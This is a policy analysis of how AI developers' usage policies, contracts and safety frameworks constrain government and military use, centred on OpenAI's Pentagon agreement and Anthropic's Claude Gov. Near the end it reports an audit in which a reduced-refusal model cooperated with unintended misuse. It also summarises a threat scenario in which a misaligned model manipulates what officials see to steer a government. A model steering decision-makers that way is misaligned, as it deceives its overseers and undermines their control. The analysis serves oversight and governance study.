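A developer can fairly easily see how people use an ordinary commercial service, because every request passes through computers that it controls or can monitor. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) sets out a process for business customers, who also have to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Anthropic also acts against accounts that violate its other terms, such as its rules on supported countries, so this is not a count of usage policy violations.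 It does show that the company can enforce rules on a large scale against people who open accounts on its public service.

Some customers can limit what a developer sees even when no state secrets are involved. Business customers of SpaceXSI can choose "zero data retention", under which the company deletes each request and answer within an hour and keeps no logs, even for safety purposes. The company could still block a dangerous request as it arrived, but it could not review a month of requests and notice that a customer had looked up half a million people, each in a separate, innocent-looking query. This seriously weakens its ability to detect surveillance, since a single lookup is rarely suspicious.

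Even a developer that keeps complete records may not recognise a violation. A request to match a list of names with bank payments could come from a bank screening its customers for fraud, which Anthropic allows if the customers have agreed to it, or from a security service looking for people who donate to an opposition party. To decide whether monitoring is "unauthorized", OpenAI also has to know what legal authority the agency has, and it may have only the agency's word for it.

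Once a developer finds a violation, it still has to act on it. Banning an individual subscriber costs the developer almost nothing, but a government contract is worth far more, and a government also regulates the companies it buys from. A developer might therefore hesitate to suspend an agency even with good evidence of a violation. OpenAI writes that sustained misalignment with a partner may lead it to narrow, suspend or end a partnership, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

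### On a classified network

Developers lose the most visibility into how a model is used when it moves to a classified network. OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. It proposes that government officials with the right authority, expertise and access oversee high-risk uses. Audit logs, misuse classifiers or other AI tools would supplement their work where the risk warrants it.

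There is a reasonable case for leaving officials in the customer's own government to detect violations of the developer's rules. They can have security clearances and legal powers that no company has, and OpenAI points out that it is neither elected nor a government oversight body. But an inspector might work hard to find illegal surveillance and take no interest in surveillance that is legal but breaks the contract.

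Outsiders can't easily tell what oversight the developers have secured. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27, 2026, which concerns classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, though this may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' equivalent agreements on classified use.

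The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands, and help staff use the system. They might notice a use that OpenAI prohibits, but their job is to make the system work for the customer, and secrecy rules would presumably limit what they could tell colleagues without clearances.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may know very little about how a military uses its model. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Others at the company may have known more, but a chief executive would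 want to find out about such a strike. Anthropic's standard policy also bans using its model to identify targets, though its contract with the Pentagon may have had different terms.

Recognising a violation also gets harder, though less so. A classifier can run alongside the model inside a closed network if the contract permits it. But someone with a security clearance has to read its alerts, and the developer can't easily improve it with examples of real misuse that its staff aren't allowed to see.

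Secrecy may affect a developer's ability to cut off a customer, though it has no direct effect on the developer's willingness to do so. If the government or another contractor runs the computers, the developer could need the cooperation of the people whose access it wants to suspend. More often, the developer would probably never consider suspending access, because it would not have learned of a violation.

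OpenAI made a similar criticism of its competitors in a statement defending its own agreement for classified use. It wrote that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work, and that its own approach offered better protection. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but its criticism of relying on usage policies seems right, since a policy that the developer cannot monitor depends mostly on the customer's willingness to follow it.

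### How easily the rules change

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's policy has 14 entries since February 2021, some of which record changes in how the company enforces its rules. Until October 2022, outside developers needed approval before releasing an application built on OpenAI's models. Two weeks after dropping that requirement, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead. Since November 2026, it has again required advance approval for police work.

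The most important change for governments came in January 2024, when OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept reports. The changelog's only entry for that year, dated January 10, describes a revision to make the policies "clearer" and give more guidance on particular services. Anyone who relied on the changelog would not have learned that the ban was gone. OpenAI still prohibits weapons work, but this does not stop an army from asking for help with logistics, cybersecurity and much intelligence analysis. The company won its Pentagon award seventeen months after the revision.

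The Intercept reports that in 2025 Google dropped its pledges not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly intended to injure people. The pledges were in Google's published AI principles, which describe how the company itself will behave, and not in the usage policy, which sets rules for its customers. Google could therefore reverse its position on weapons without changing the usage policy, which is still dated December 2024. In July 2025 Google received its own Pentagon contract.

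Smaller edits can be hard to interpret. In January 2025, xAI listed "espionage, spying, stalking" among the activities it banned. The current list includes espionage and stalking but not spying. xAI may have removed the word because it was redundant, or because a lawyer thought it described the work of some government customers. The published policy includes no explanation of the change.

Flexibility also has benefits. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and its *Usage policy update* (2025) relaxed a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content because the ban had hindered policy research and civic education. Developers also add restrictions as they learn about new kinds of misuse. But a company can remove a ban on military use with no more notice or outside approval than it needs to correct an unclear sentence, and an agency that finds a rule inconvenient has good reason to press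 for a change.

### The complaints of 2025

In September 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's usage policy had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agencies felt stifled by the policy's limits on surveillance and police work. An administration official complained that the policy made a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs.

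Anthropic was willing to work with the government. It had offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 and developed Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Agencies were using Claude for purposes such as cybersecurity. The dispute was about domestic surveillance, where Anthropic's rules had fewer exceptions than its competitors' rules. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's policy at the time restricted "unauthorized monitoring", which might not rule out monitoring that the law allowed.

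The complaints are good evidence that a usage policy can constrain a government customer, because officials had little reason to object to a rule that did not restrict them. But they do not show that Anthropic could have caught an agency breaking the rule, since Gizmodo's account does not describe any agency that Anthropic had detected and suspended. The policy seems to have worked mainly because the customers, or the contractors and lawyers advising them, took its text seriously. That kind of compliance could continue on a classified network, but it depends on officials caring about keeping to a contract.

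It's also possible that the policy changed which model the agencies used without changing how much surveillance they did. An agency that could not use Claude to follow someone could look for a supplier with looser rules, or use older software. Gizmodo's account does not show whether any agency did either.

Anthropic had rewritten its law enforcement rules shortly before the complaints became public. It said the revision, which took effect on September 15, 2025, clarified the language without changing what was allowed. The tracking ban that Gizmodo quoted covered a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication". The 2026 version adds online activities and associations, and explicitly covers analysis of data already collected. Anthropic did not weaken its public text under the pressure, so an agency that wanted Claude for this kind of tracking would have to negotiate its own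 terms.

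## Government exceptions and the "any lawful use" standard

A developer can give a government agency looser terms than its published usage policy in two ways. It can keep its list of bans and grant an exception for particular work, or it can drop the list for that agency and accept any lawful use. The choice matters most for uses nobody foresaw when they signed the contract. An agency with only an exception needs the developer's agreement before starting a new use, while an agency bound only by the law can go ahead without asking.

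### Exceptions that the developer grants

Anthropic announced exceptions in 2024, when it began offering two of its models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud marketplace. The exceptions allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, provided they had legal authority for the work. Anthropic's examples included combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to respond. Every other restriction stayed in force, including the bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations.

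An analyst at one of these agencies could therefore ask Claude to search foreign news reports for signs of a coming invasion, but not to pick targets for a strike on the invading army, even if the agency had legal authority to plan the strike. The exceptions also applied only to models in a lower-risk class under Anthropic's safety framework.

The clause on government contracts in Anthropic's current usage policy is broader. It names no particular kind of work and lets the company "tailor use restrictions" for government customers as long as the resulting terms and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

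The words "in Anthropic's judgment" mean that an agency must persuade the company to grant an exception, and showing that its work is lawful is not enough. But the clause does not name any ban that Anthropic must keep. The 2024 wording made clear that the ban on weapons design remained, whereas under the present wording a contract could relax that ban too if Anthropic thought the safeguards were good enough. The clause also does not mention the two red lines (uses it will not permit even to a government) that Anthropic has publicly named, which are mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

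### The law in place of the policy

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that developers should no longer make these judgments. In a memo of January 9, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy that requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.

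The memo removes only the developer's additional rules. The Constitution, statutes and the laws of war still apply to the military, whatever its suppliers agree to. Defense One (2026) took the instruction to mean that a use of AI would have to meet the general legal standard for force, not a higher one. Hegseth did not say who would settle disagreements about what is lawful.

Changing the contract may not be enough for the Pentagon, because a model can refuse a request that the contract allows. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Tillipman thinks Hegseth's phrase about constraints reasonably covers such refusals as well as contract terms. This reading fits the request for "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed document described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

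Speed was another motive. Hegseth wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Negotiating permitted uses one by one with every supplier would make that timetable hard to meet.

The main argument for the standard is that no single company should control the military's rules. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, quote the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as drawing this conclusion. He has a point, since Americans can vote out a government that spies on them but not a developer's board. Some of the Pentagon's critics share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that states are ultimately responsible for decisions about targeting and about limits on military AI.

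But the argument works only if legislators and courts have made rules for the use in question. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. If Congress has not dealt with a use, the standard permits it. Tillipman objects that rules on surveillance and lethal targeting should come from Congress and the courts, not contracts, whichever side wins the negotiation. That seems right to me as a general design principle, but it leaves open what a developer should sign in the meantime.

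The standard may also spread beyond the military. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a contract clause requiring that AI systems be available for "any lawful" government purpose. The draft would also prohibit an AI system from refusing to produce data or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Civilian agencies include the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which had trouble with Anthropic's policy in 2025.

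### The companies that had accepted by May 2026

OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, were the first to accept "any lawful use", according to Curry's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with those three and with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic, which had refused the standard, was not among them.

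These eight companies do not all supply the same thing. Curry describes Amazon and Microsoft as providers of computing infrastructure, and Warren pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model publicly.

It is also unclear whether the companies all accepted the same terms. The Pentagon's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*, used the phrase "lawful operational use". The word "operational" might narrow the standard or might mean nothing. Warren complained on July 6, two days before Hegseth's deadline, that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond that phrase. She asked whether the eight companies' contracts had identical language and whether any company had obtained narrower terms than the Pentagon offered Anthropic.

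### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27 and published some of the wording the next day, which is why this contract has drawn so much scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) begins with three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The contract clauses that follow are narrower than the red lines in several places.

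The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety ...". This reverses the usual arrangement, because every lawful use is permitted unless a later clause prohibits it. OpenAI's standard ban on weapons use does not apply. The qualifications add little, since the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and the published text does not identify the protocols.

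OpenAI's model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The word "independently" could allow the model to rank targets for an officer to approve. More importantly, the clause does not forbid the model from directing a weapon if no law, regulation or policy requires human control over it.

OpenAI's contract cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. As the contract presents it, the directive also requires rigorous testing before deployment, which is useful but doesn't rule out autonomous weapons that pass the tests.

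The clause on other high-stakes decisions similarly bars the model from taking over a decision for which the same authorities require human approval. The model could presumably take over one for which they don't, although OpenAI's red line has no such condition.

The contract requires the Pentagon to handle private information in intelligence work in line with listed authorities, including the Fourth Amendment (which prohibits unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333 on intelligence gathering. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

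The government has run very large surveillance programmes under these authorities. One of them collected Americans' phone records nationwide for a decade under a provision of FISA (Laperruque, 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*). The word "unconstrained" also leaves room here, as in OpenAI's published principles, for programmes that have some internal rules. Axios' *Scoop* on the March amendment explained that the term "private information" in the February wording left open location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers.

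The contract forbids using AI for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Act restricts the use of the military as a police force. Because the exception covers everything the law allows, the clause forbids only what was already illegal.

### The March amendment

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the Pentagon within days, after a public backlash. On March 2 the company published two new sentences, though Axios reported at the time that nobody had formally signed them. The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

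The reference to commercially acquired data improves on the February text, which left such data out, and it covers using the data as well as buying them. The Pentagon's stated understanding should also help OpenAI in a dispute, because the Pentagon would find it harder to argue later that the deal never covered purchased data.

Most of the criticism concerns the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies distinguish between targeting people and picking up other people's data along the way, which they call incidental collection. An agency that buys a worldwide set of phone locations to follow foreigners knows that it will include Americans, but can claim that it isn't surveilling them intentionally. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results.

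A US official has relied on such a word before. In 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents that Edward Snowden disclosed a few months later showed that it did so routinely, as The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) notes.

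"Surveillance" is also a problem because, according to Laperruque, the government has long used the word only for collecting data, so searching data it already holds does not count. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would regard using a model to build dossiers on private citizens as surveillance. OpenAI can reasonably answer that the amendment mentions the "use" of bought data, which there would be little reason to do if only collection counted. But the laws that the contract cites contain no general definition of "tracking" or "monitoring", and OpenAI has not indicated that the contract defines them.

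"U.S. persons and nationals" also leaves some people out. In American surveillance law, a US person is broadly a citizen or permanent resident. If the contract uses the term that way, the amendment does not protect a foreign student in Chicago or a worker on a temporary visa.

The amendment also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". The phrase could reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the structure of the contract favours the second reading. If she is right, the new sentences add much less than they seem to.

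### Intelligence agencies

On the same day, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. This would be the firmest limit in the deal, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions or on how surveillance is defined. But it is not in the two sentences of contract language that OpenAI published, and critics questioned whether it was binding.

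OpenAI may not intend to exclude intelligence agencies such as the NSA permanently. The company wrote that serving them would require a new agreement, while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification", which sounds like a smaller step. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

The exclusion also applies to specific organisations, not to intelligence work in general. Military units outside the intelligence agencies gather and analyse intelligence too, and OpenAI evidently expected some of this work, since the contract has a clause on intelligence activities. Laperruque asks what happens when a joint task force includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency gets another part of the Pentagon to run a request for it.

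Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command, but it does show that a permitted customer can be organisationally close to an excluded one. General Paul Nakasone, who later joined OpenAI's board, led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

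Mulligan also told a colleague that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering. But Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that a military unit operating under Title 10, which generally covers military operations, can analyse the same bought data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that leaving out Title 50 narrows the permitted uses but "doesn't solve the problem".

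### If the law or the policy changes

Many of these clauses depend on outside rules, so it matters whether the contract refers to those rules as they stood in February 2026 or as they stand when the Pentagon uses the model. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", and that its systems must therefore stay within those standards even if the government later loosens them.

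The published clauses support this only in part.

| Authority | Who can change it | How the published clauses refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Courts can reinterpret it; an amendment needs Congress and the states | By name |
| National Security Act, FISA, Posse Comitatus Act | Congress | By name |
| Executive Order 12333 | The president | By number |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | By number and date (January 25, 2023) |
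| "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives" | The Pentagon | In general terms |

Only Directive 3000.09 has a date that identifies a version. (Two statutes have years in their names, 1947 and 1978, but those are the years Congress passed them, and it has amended both since.) If the Pentagon replaced the directive in 2027 with one that required less testing, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the 2023 testing rules still applied to its models.

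The rule on human control would be harder to defend, because the published wording applies it where "Department policy requires human control" without specifying the date of that policy. If a new policy stopped requiring human control over, say, drones that attack other drones, the Pentagon could argue that the contract no longer prohibited OpenAI's model from directing them. OpenAI would have to reply that "policy" meant the policy of February 2026.

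*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) reaches a similar view. It accepts that the contract cites a current directive but, based on the language OpenAI has shared, rejects the claim that later changes would make no difference. Jain likewise told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing. The unpublished part of the contract may have stronger wording, which would settle the matter. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post for which readers researched national security law, quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying the company "intended" the phrase to mean the law at the time of the contract. One side's account of its intentions is much weaker evidence than a sentence in the contract would be.

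Tighter laws would not raise this difficulty. If Congress required a warrant for buying location data, the Pentagon would have to obey the new law, however the contract defined "lawful". Fixing the rules as they stood in 2026 therefore helps OpenAI only if the government later relaxes them.

The Pentagon had already signaled that it might change its own AI rules. In the January memo, Hegseth ordered his AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. The Pentagon can thus rewrite some of the rules that limit it under this contract, and it has told its staff to look for rules that slow AI down. This does not mean that it has weakened Directive 3000.09.

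### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, because it combines the contract with technical controls and its own staff. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates the safeguards around them, including classifiers that it can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. The company says this allows it to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

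OpenAI's main answer on autonomous weapons is the contract's requirement that its models run only in the cloud. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on the device itself. This argument is sensible for a drone that loses its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could send it instructions.

OpenAI reports that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Laperruque finds this hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's request for an explicit ban, which suggested to him that the government thinks some mass surveillance is lawful. The Pentagon said it objected to a private company dictating terms, and an official told Axios that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Laperruque's explanation and the Pentagon's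 could both be partly true.

OpenAI weakened its case with a factual mistake. Asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan answered that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept noted that a declassified government report from 2022 describes the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data. Senator Ron Wyden, who has exposed several of these programmes, said the Pentagon had bought and analysed vast amounts of Americans' data for years.

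The technical controls are probably the strongest part of the defence, because a classifier can stop a request before any harm happens. Tillipman agrees that they may be the most meaningful protection on paper, but she points out that the published text does not settle what happens if a classifier blocks a request that Pentagon lawyers have approved. OpenAI could say that it retains full discretion over its safety stack, and the Pentagon could say that it paid to use the models for all lawful purposes. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to tolerate a safety stack that annoyed it. OpenAI could lose that commercial advantage if a competitor offered an equally good model with fewer blocks.

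OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Termination would end future use but not undo past use. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Much of the reporting suggests that these AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules. In that case, OpenAI has only the dispute rights it negotiated, which are not public.

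OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects its three red lines, but the government redacted too much of the contract for outsiders to check.

### Bought location data under four sets of terms

Suppose a military command that is not an intelligence agency buys a year of location records from a data broker without a warrant. The records come from a weather app and show where 50 million phones were every few minutes. They contain no names, but a phone's location at night usually identifies its owner. The command asks an AI model to write a profile of every owner, listing their home, workplace, place of worship, the clinics they visited and the people whose phones are often nearby.

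The military has already done something close to this without the model. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of them were Americans, the data covered nearly a million Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and its lawyers approved.

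The law on such purchases is less settled than that approval suggests. Jain describes buying such data as lawful under current US law. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant for electronic location tracking. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking purchases are different, and no independent court has ruled on them. So the command's lawyers would probably approve the purchase, and nobody outside the government would have reviewed their reasoning.

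The answers depend partly on who uses the app, so the table separates an app used mainly by Americans from a foreign app with, say, 500,000 Americans among its 50 million users.

| Terms | May the command profile everyone in mainly American data? | May it profile everyone in mainly foreign data? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard usage policy | No | No |
| Anthropic's 2024 exception, if the command qualifies | No | Probably, for foreign intelligence |
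| "Any lawful use" with no other limits | Yes, if its lawyers are right | Yes, if its lawyers are right |
| OpenAI's contract after the March amendment | Probably not | Unclear |

The case is simplest under Anthropic's standard policy, which forbids tracking people without consent, even through data that someone else has already collected. Anthropic permits tracking in consumer apps that users have opted into, but not for a prohibited purpose such as surveillance, so the command could not rely on users having agreed to share their location with the app. The broker also could not use Claude to build the profiles for sale to the command.

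Under the 2024 exception, the command would have to show that it was doing foreign intelligence analysis with legal authority. It could hardly show this for a database of Americans, so the ordinary ban on tracking would still apply. The foreign data would probably qualify if the command had a real intelligence purpose, such as finding the members of a sabotage network. But profiling all 50 million people to find a few dozen saboteurs would stretch the exception. Anthropic's announcement does not address what the command should do about the 500,000 Americans.

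If the contract's only standard is "any lawful use", the developer has no contractual grounds to object to either request unless it can show that the command is breaking the law. It would have to challenge a legal theory that the government has not published, about data that the developer may not be allowed to see, and the command could continue in the meantime.

OpenAI's February wording would probably have led to the same result, because data for sale to any buyer are arguably not "private information". The March amendment changes the result for the mainly American data, because the command would be deliberately using commercially acquired information to record where identifiable Americans live, work and worship. It could still argue that analysing data it already holds is not surveillance, but I think most readers of the clause would call this tracking.

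The word "deliberate" could make the ban ineffective when the data are mainly about foreigners. The command would say that it wanted profiles of foreigners and that the Americans in the data were incidental. OpenAI could answer that a request to profile everyone is a deliberate request to profile the Americans too, which seems the better reading. The command could largely avoid the argument by having the model leave out phones that spend most nights in the United States. That would protect most of the Americans, and OpenAI could have made it a condition of the contract.

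OpenAI would also have to recognise that the request violated its clause, but coordinates and device numbers alone do not reveal whether the phones' owners are Americans. It would probably have to ask the command whose phones they were and why it wanted the profiles.

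## Whether safety frameworks apply to models supplied to governments

A government contract can replace a developer's usage policy, but it has no obvious effect on the safety framework, which is a promise the developer made outside the contract. Even a developer that accepts any lawful use should therefore test its models for dangerous abilities and maintain the protections it has promised. But each framework covers only certain models, and these may not include the government-only versions that agencies often use.

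### Which models the frameworks cover

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework requires each Risk Report to cover "all publicly deployed models", a term Anthropic does not define. Each report must also cover models that run only inside the company if they could pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, does not fit well into either the "publicly deployed" or the internal group. The public can't use it, because it runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. But it isn't internal either, because Anthropic supplies it to outside customers. On a narrow reading of "publicly deployed", Anthropic could leave Claude Gov out of every Risk Report without breaching its framework. On a broader reading, the term covers any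 model supplied to customers outside the company, whether they are government agencies or banks.

Some evidence favours the broader reading. The same part of the framework opens with a commitment to cover the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions", and this commitment does not mention the public. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 and described them as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models", and the first one did discuss Claude Gov. But the framework also lets Anthropic include extra models voluntarily without creating further commitments. So Anthropic probably means to cover government models, but it could stop doing so without changing its policy.

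The narrow reading would matter most for biological weapons. Suppose Anthropic trained a model for a biodefence agency that was far better at designing pathogens than anything it sold to the public. The rule on internal models would not require a Risk Report to cover this model, because that rule concerns only misalignment and automated research. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis whenever it "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model, but that promise would not apply either. The company would still have its general plan to maintain protections against such weapons, but it would have no clear duty to tell anyone how those protections worked for this model.

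OpenAI's wording fits government customers better. Its Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, and a classified military network is external to OpenAI on any ordinary reading. The framework also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Deploying a military version that refuses fewer requests could easily qualify, though OpenAI would decide whether it does.

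In the September 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind promises to review its safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. The previous version referred to general availability, a stage that a model sold only to government agencies might never reach. "External launch" probably includes such a model.

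### Secrecy and the review of contracts

Even when a Risk Report covers a government model, the public version may contain little about it. Anthropic may remove material to comply with "national security restrictions" or contractual obligations to third parties. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

The exception for contracts is more worrying than the one for classified information, because Anthropic negotiates its own confidentiality clauses but cannot choose whether a fact is classified. An agency that disliked publicity could ask for a clause forbidding Anthropic to discuss how the agency's model differs from the commercial one. Anthropic could then leave those differences out of its Risk Report and still comply with its framework.

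Outside reviewers see more than the public does. Anthropic may withhold material from them only if the law prohibits sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights. The law presumably prohibits sharing classified information, at least with a reviewer who lacks a clearance. An outside review is mandatory only when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times.

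Anthropic must share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. This is a useful check on ordinary secrets, but it seems unlikely to work for military ones. The company could hardly share classified details with 200 people unless they all had clearances and a need to know, so those details would probably never enter the document.

The February 2026 Risk Report has two redactions in its short discussion of Claude Gov. Anthropic attributes both to protecting intellectual property, not to national security. One directly follows a passage about the model's greater willingness to help with misuse. That reason may well be accurate, since the missing text could describe how the company trained the model. But because of the redaction, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of misuse the model had become more willing to help with.

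The Responsible Scaling Officer's review of major contracts happens earlier and could in principle stop a bad term before anyone signs it. The framework lists deployment partnerships as an example of what the officer reviews, and a $200 million contract with the Pentagon would surely count as major.

The same officer approves relevant deployment decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". One person could therefore decide that "publicly deployed" excludes Claude Gov and then conclude that a contract for Claude Gov complies with the framework. Anthropic does not promise to publish the results of these reviews. Staff who disagree can report suspected noncompliance, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer, but they would first need to know what the contract says.

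### How Anthropic tested Claude Gov

The February report contains the first alignment results that Anthropic published for a Claude Gov model. The model was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company had given a small amount of extra training so that it would refuse fewer requests in classified settings.

Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model plays users in invented situations and another scores how the tested model behaved. The model playing the users was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 with reduced refusals. Citing infrastructure limitations, Anthropic used a somewhat simpler setup than for its main models, though it did not think the difference important. It skipped the rest of its usual assessment, reasoning that such light training would leave the model's capabilities, and to a lesser extent its internal workings, close to those of the ordinary Sonnet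 4.5.

Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that Anthropic would ordinarily treat as misuse. Anthropic intended some of this increase, because military users need a model that will discuss weapons. But in some cases the model also cooperated with requests that Anthropic had not meant to affect. Anthropic suggested that training the model to refuse less often on one set of requests may have reduced its refusals on others. The audit found little or no change in deception or sabotage, and Anthropic saw no reason for specific concern about those risks.

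Anthropic accepted that the extra cooperation might matter for misuse but did not consider it highly relevant to the threat under discussion, a model acting against the people who rely on it. That was reasonable in that chapter, but no other chapter covered misuse by a government. The analysis of known biological and chemical weapons focuses on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on individuals or small groups with limited resources. The most informative finding about what an agency could do with Claude Gov therefore came up as an aside in a test for something else.

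The audit also covered only one model, which it tested in simulated conversations. In its inventory, Anthropic lists the alignment of the other Claude Gov versions as "unknown". It writes that agencies use the Claude Gov models for a variety of purposes and that "we do not currently monitor usage". Since Anthropic had no monitoring of its own in February 2026, it is less surprising that its chief executive could not tell Bloomberg News whether Claude had played a part in a particular air strike.

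### The threat inside governments

The February report considers governments directly, as the last of eight pathways by which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, officials use a model very widely to gather and summarise information, and the model would choose what to show important decision-makers in order to steer the government toward its own ends. Leaving aside use within frontier AI companies, Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the risk from misaligned models.

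In this scenario, the model behaves dangerously and the government is the victim. A model that did exactly what an official wanted would count as a success under this pathway. For example, if an official asks Claude for a list of protesters and gets an accurate one, Claude has not deceived the official.

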